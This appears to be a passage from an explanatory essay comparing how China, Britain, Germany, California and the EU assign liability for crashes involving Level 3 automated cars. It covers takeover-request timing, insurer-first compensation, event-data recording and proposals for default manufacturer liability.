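China is introducing conditional automation (Level 3) through a pilot programme that four ministries announced in 2023. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Companies chosen for the pilot run the cars.

After a crash in the pilot, the insurer pays first. The company using the car then pays any remaining compensation that its side owes, and can recover the money from a manufacturer, software developer or safety operator who was at fault. As in Britain, the victim does not have to work out which of them made the mistake.

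The Chinese government has restricted how carmakers describe partial automation. In April 2025, weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do. They were to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" and call it "combined driver assistance". British and Chinese regulators are both trying to prevent advertisements from contradicting the manual about what the driver must do.

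### UN approval and EU product liability

The UN's vehicle regulations govern whether a car can go on sale in the countries that apply them. They don't determine who pays after a crash, but a court may use them to judge whether a design was good enough. Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping, requires a car to give its user at least ten seconds to take over before it starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A broader regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft, as the UK government describes it, sets no minimum time and leaves the manufacturer to justify the time it chooses in a safety case.

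The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defective product, even if the company was not careless. The 1985 directive did the same, but it was unclear whether it covered software. The new one explicitly covers software, and a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a safety update.

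The new directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. But the old rules will generally still apply to a car that went on sale in November 2026, even if it crashes in 2030.

### One crash under three laws

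Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 60 km/h on a motorway detects that roadworks have closed its lane ahead. It gives its user ten seconds to take over. The user is watching a film and does nothing, so the car sounds another alert and begins to slow down. Two seconds later the user grabs the wheel, swerves out of the lane and seriously injures a pedestrian who was standing beside a broken-down van and had done nothing wrong.

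| | Britain, once the 2024 Act is in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the pedestrian first | The car's insurer | The car's insurer, on behalf of the keeper and driver | Usually the user's insurer, up to the policy limit; the manufacturer only if it settles or loses in court |
| Who can be prosecuted | The user | The user | The user |
| What the company may face | Orders, fines or loss of authorisation if the car broke the rules | Fines or a recall if the car was defective | Loss of its state permit, or a federal recall |
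| Who can recover the money | The insurer, from the manufacturer, if it proves a defect or negligence | The same | A defendant who has paid more than their share, from the other |

In Britain, an injured pedestrian doesn't need to know whether the person or the system was driving to claim compensation. If the car helped cause the crash, for example by asking the user too late to take over, the insurer is liable under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If only the user was at fault, the same insurer pays under the ordinary motor policy, which must cover both the person and the system.

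The British user could face a charge of causing serious injury by careless driving, because the ten seconds had run out. Their defence could be that the car had failed to deal safely with the missed request. Once they produced enough evidence to raise this defence, prosecutors would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But to use the basic immunity, the user has to prove that they were in charge of a self-driving car and that the transition period had not ended.

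In Germany, prosecutors could charge the driver with negligently causing bodily harm. The law requires the driver to take over without culpable delay, and does not guarantee ten seconds in which to do it. German criminal law applies only to people, so prosecutors could not charge the manufacturer and would have to find an individual engineer or manager who had been negligent.

The California pedestrian could end up with much less money. Suppose the injuries cost $300,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and a jury adds $200,000 for pain and suffering. The jury finds the car defective and puts 60% of the blame on the user and 40% on the manufacturer. Under California law, the manufacturer may have to pay all of the $300,000 but only 40% of the rest, or $80,000. If the user has no savings and only the state's minimum insurance of $30,000, the pedestrian gets $410,000. The manufacturer can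 ask the user to repay $180,000 but is unlikely to get it. If the jury finds no defect, the pedestrian gets only the $30,000 from the user's insurance.

If the car had hit the pedestrian eight seconds after the request, while still driving itself, the British user would be immune and the insurer would pay under the 2018 Act. A German court would have to decide whether eight seconds of watching a film was too long. In California, lawyers would argue the same question before a jury.

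### How much takeover time is fair

Ten seconds is a long time for a car to cope alone. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in that time, so it must either detect a problem that far ahead or be able to handle it without help. Ten seconds is still a short time for a distracted person to understand the road. Most people take the controls within a few seconds of a request, but some need much longer, and a person may grab the wheel before understanding what is happening.

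Before Germany's Level 3 law took effect, the country's consumer federation, vzbv, objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill did not define when a takeover request counted as timely. Britain's Act doesn't set a specific time either, and the government has asked whether it should.

If the law fixes a minimum time for taking over after the system requests it, users know the least time they will have before they become responsible, but that minimum may be too short at a complicated junction and needlessly long on a clear road. A manufacturer that sets the time itself can adapt it to the situation, but it also gains by choosing a short time, because the user becomes responsible sooner. The law could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum of ten seconds and imposing a duty to give more time when the situation requires it. In the US, William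 Widen and Philip Koopman have proposed that a person should bear no blame for at least ten seconds after a request, and for longer if a reasonable driver would need it.

### When the system switches off just before impact

If a car hands over control one second before a crash, its user technically becomes the driver. At 110 km/h, the car travels 31 metres in that second, and the user cannot look up, understand the danger and stop within that distance.

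Under Britain's Act, a user who has taken over from the car stays immune if the offence results from something the car did while driving itself and a careful and competent driver could not have avoided it after taking over. German law makes drivers prove they were not at fault to escape civil liability, which should be easy if the car gave them only one second to take over. In California, the timing of the handover would be evidence for a jury.

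Cases are harder when the system hands control back three or four seconds before impact. An alert driver might have braked in time, but a Level 3 user was allowed to be reading. Courts should judge the user as someone who has just looked up from a book, because the manufacturer sold the car on the promise that they could read one. The British test compares the user with a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances", which allows a court to do that.

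### Who holds the data

All of these rules depend on a reliable record of who was in control and when. A difference of one second can determine whether the user is treated as a victim or a suspect. In Britain, an injured user can claim compensation from the insurer if the record shows that the system was driving, but an ordinary policy pays nothing for the user's own injuries if the record shows that they were driving and caused the crash.

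German law requires a Level 3 car to record when control passes between driver and system, when the car requests a takeover and when it develops a fault. The Bundestag's research service says the purpose is to preserve evidence. The car's keeper must make the data available to an injured person who needs it for a claim. Whoever holds the data normally deletes it after six months, or after three years if the car has been in a crash.

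The UK government is considering making companies keep such records for 39 months, which covers the three years a victim has to sue plus three months to retrieve the data. It may also make them share the records with insurers. Manufacturers accept that insurers need to know who was driving, but want to limit what else they receive. Insurers also want to know where the car was, because liability may change if the system was on outside its authorised area. Saving the location only at handovers and crashes would give insurers most of the information they need while revealing less about where the owner has been.

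A right to the data is of little use if the company can lose the data or says it doesn't exist, as Tesla did in the Benavides case. The EU's new presumption gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep good records, because a company that fails to produce the evidence may lose the dispute over whether there was a defect.

### What a manufacturer's promise is worth

Some carmakers have offered to accept liability without waiting for a law. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would take full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes-Benz later said it would take responsibility for crashes caused by Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, provided the user had met their duties. In 2025 BYD promised to cover losses caused by its automated parking feature in China.

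Mercedes-Benz's promise to accept liability while its system is driving may add little, because in Germany the keeper's insurer has to pay the victim anyway and the company is already liable for defects. The promise would matter if the company paid without requiring proof of a defect, but a press statement does not establish that it will. The statement also leaves open the most likely dispute, whether the user responded properly to a takeover request. A pedestrian has no contract with the carmaker and might be unable to enforce the promise. The promise also cannot protect the user from prosecution, because only the state can grant immunity.

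Buyers can still learn something from the promises, because a company that expected frequent crashes would be reluctant to make one. But such a promise is easier to make for a system that rarely runs. Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways at limited speeds, and Mercedes-Benz left it out of the revised S-Class it launched in January 2026.

### Should the manufacturer pay by default?

The law could make manufacturers pay for every crash their systems cause while driving, even if no one proves a defect. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a version of this in 2019 for highly automated vehicles. The manufacturer writes the software, decides where it will run and can fix a whole fleet with one update, while the user can do almost nothing to make the software safer. Having to pay for every crash would give the manufacturer a reason to prevent as many as it can, including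 those that no court would have blamed on a defect.

Proving a defect is also expensive. Someone injured by a human driver can show that the driver ran a red light, but someone injured by a defective car may need experts to explain what was wrong with its software and how a better design would have worked. For an injury such as a broken leg, this may cost more than the victim would receive in damages.

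Opponents say that this would make automated cars more expensive and delay a technology that could save lives, but the cost may be modest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 Level 3 cars each drive themselves for 2,000 miles a year and cause one injury crash every 2 million miles. That makes 100 crashes a year, and if each costs $200,000, the total is $20 million a year, or $200 per car. The manufacturer would add this to the price, but the owner's insurance should become cheaper because the insurer would no longer pay for these crashes. Large jury awards could raise the cost, so a law that made manufacturers pay by default might also have to limit punitive damages.

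A more serious objection is that the rule would treat two equally dangerous cars differently. In many places, a victim gets nothing if a human driver hits them without being careless, but under the rule the manufacturer would pay if software did the same. This could discourage companies from selling software that is safer than people. Germany largely avoids the problem by making the keeper of every car liable without fault. Widen and Koopman instead suggest holding the software to the standard of a careful human driver and making the manufacturer pay when it falls short. The victim would then only have to show that the car ran the red light.

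Britain's insurer-first system gives victims most of the benefit without making the manufacturer pay for everything. Its weakness is that insurers may decide a small claim is not worth the expense of suing a carmaker. Owners would then pay for bad software through their premiums, and the manufacturer would have less reason to improve it. Insurers could charge more to cover cars that crash often, which would hurt sales, but they need good data to do this.

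The case for holding the manufacturer liable by default is strongest at Level 4, where no user shares the driving. At Level 3, the case is still strong while the system is driving and during the time the user is given to take over, because the user is doing what the manufacturer said they could. Once that time runs out, the user's conduct should count in deciding who is liable, as it does in Britain.

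Extending the rule to Level 2 is harder to justify. The driver is supposed to prevent crashes, and a manufacturer that paid for all of them would also pay for those caused by drivers who texted or drank. People can already sue a company for a design defect if its system makes inattention too easy, although such claims are slow and expensive. A carmaker can therefore reduce its legal risk by selling a very capable system as Level 2 and leaving the driver responsible for it. Stricter treatment of Level 3 makes that choice more attractive, unless the country also sets strict standards for driver monitoring and marketing at Level 2.
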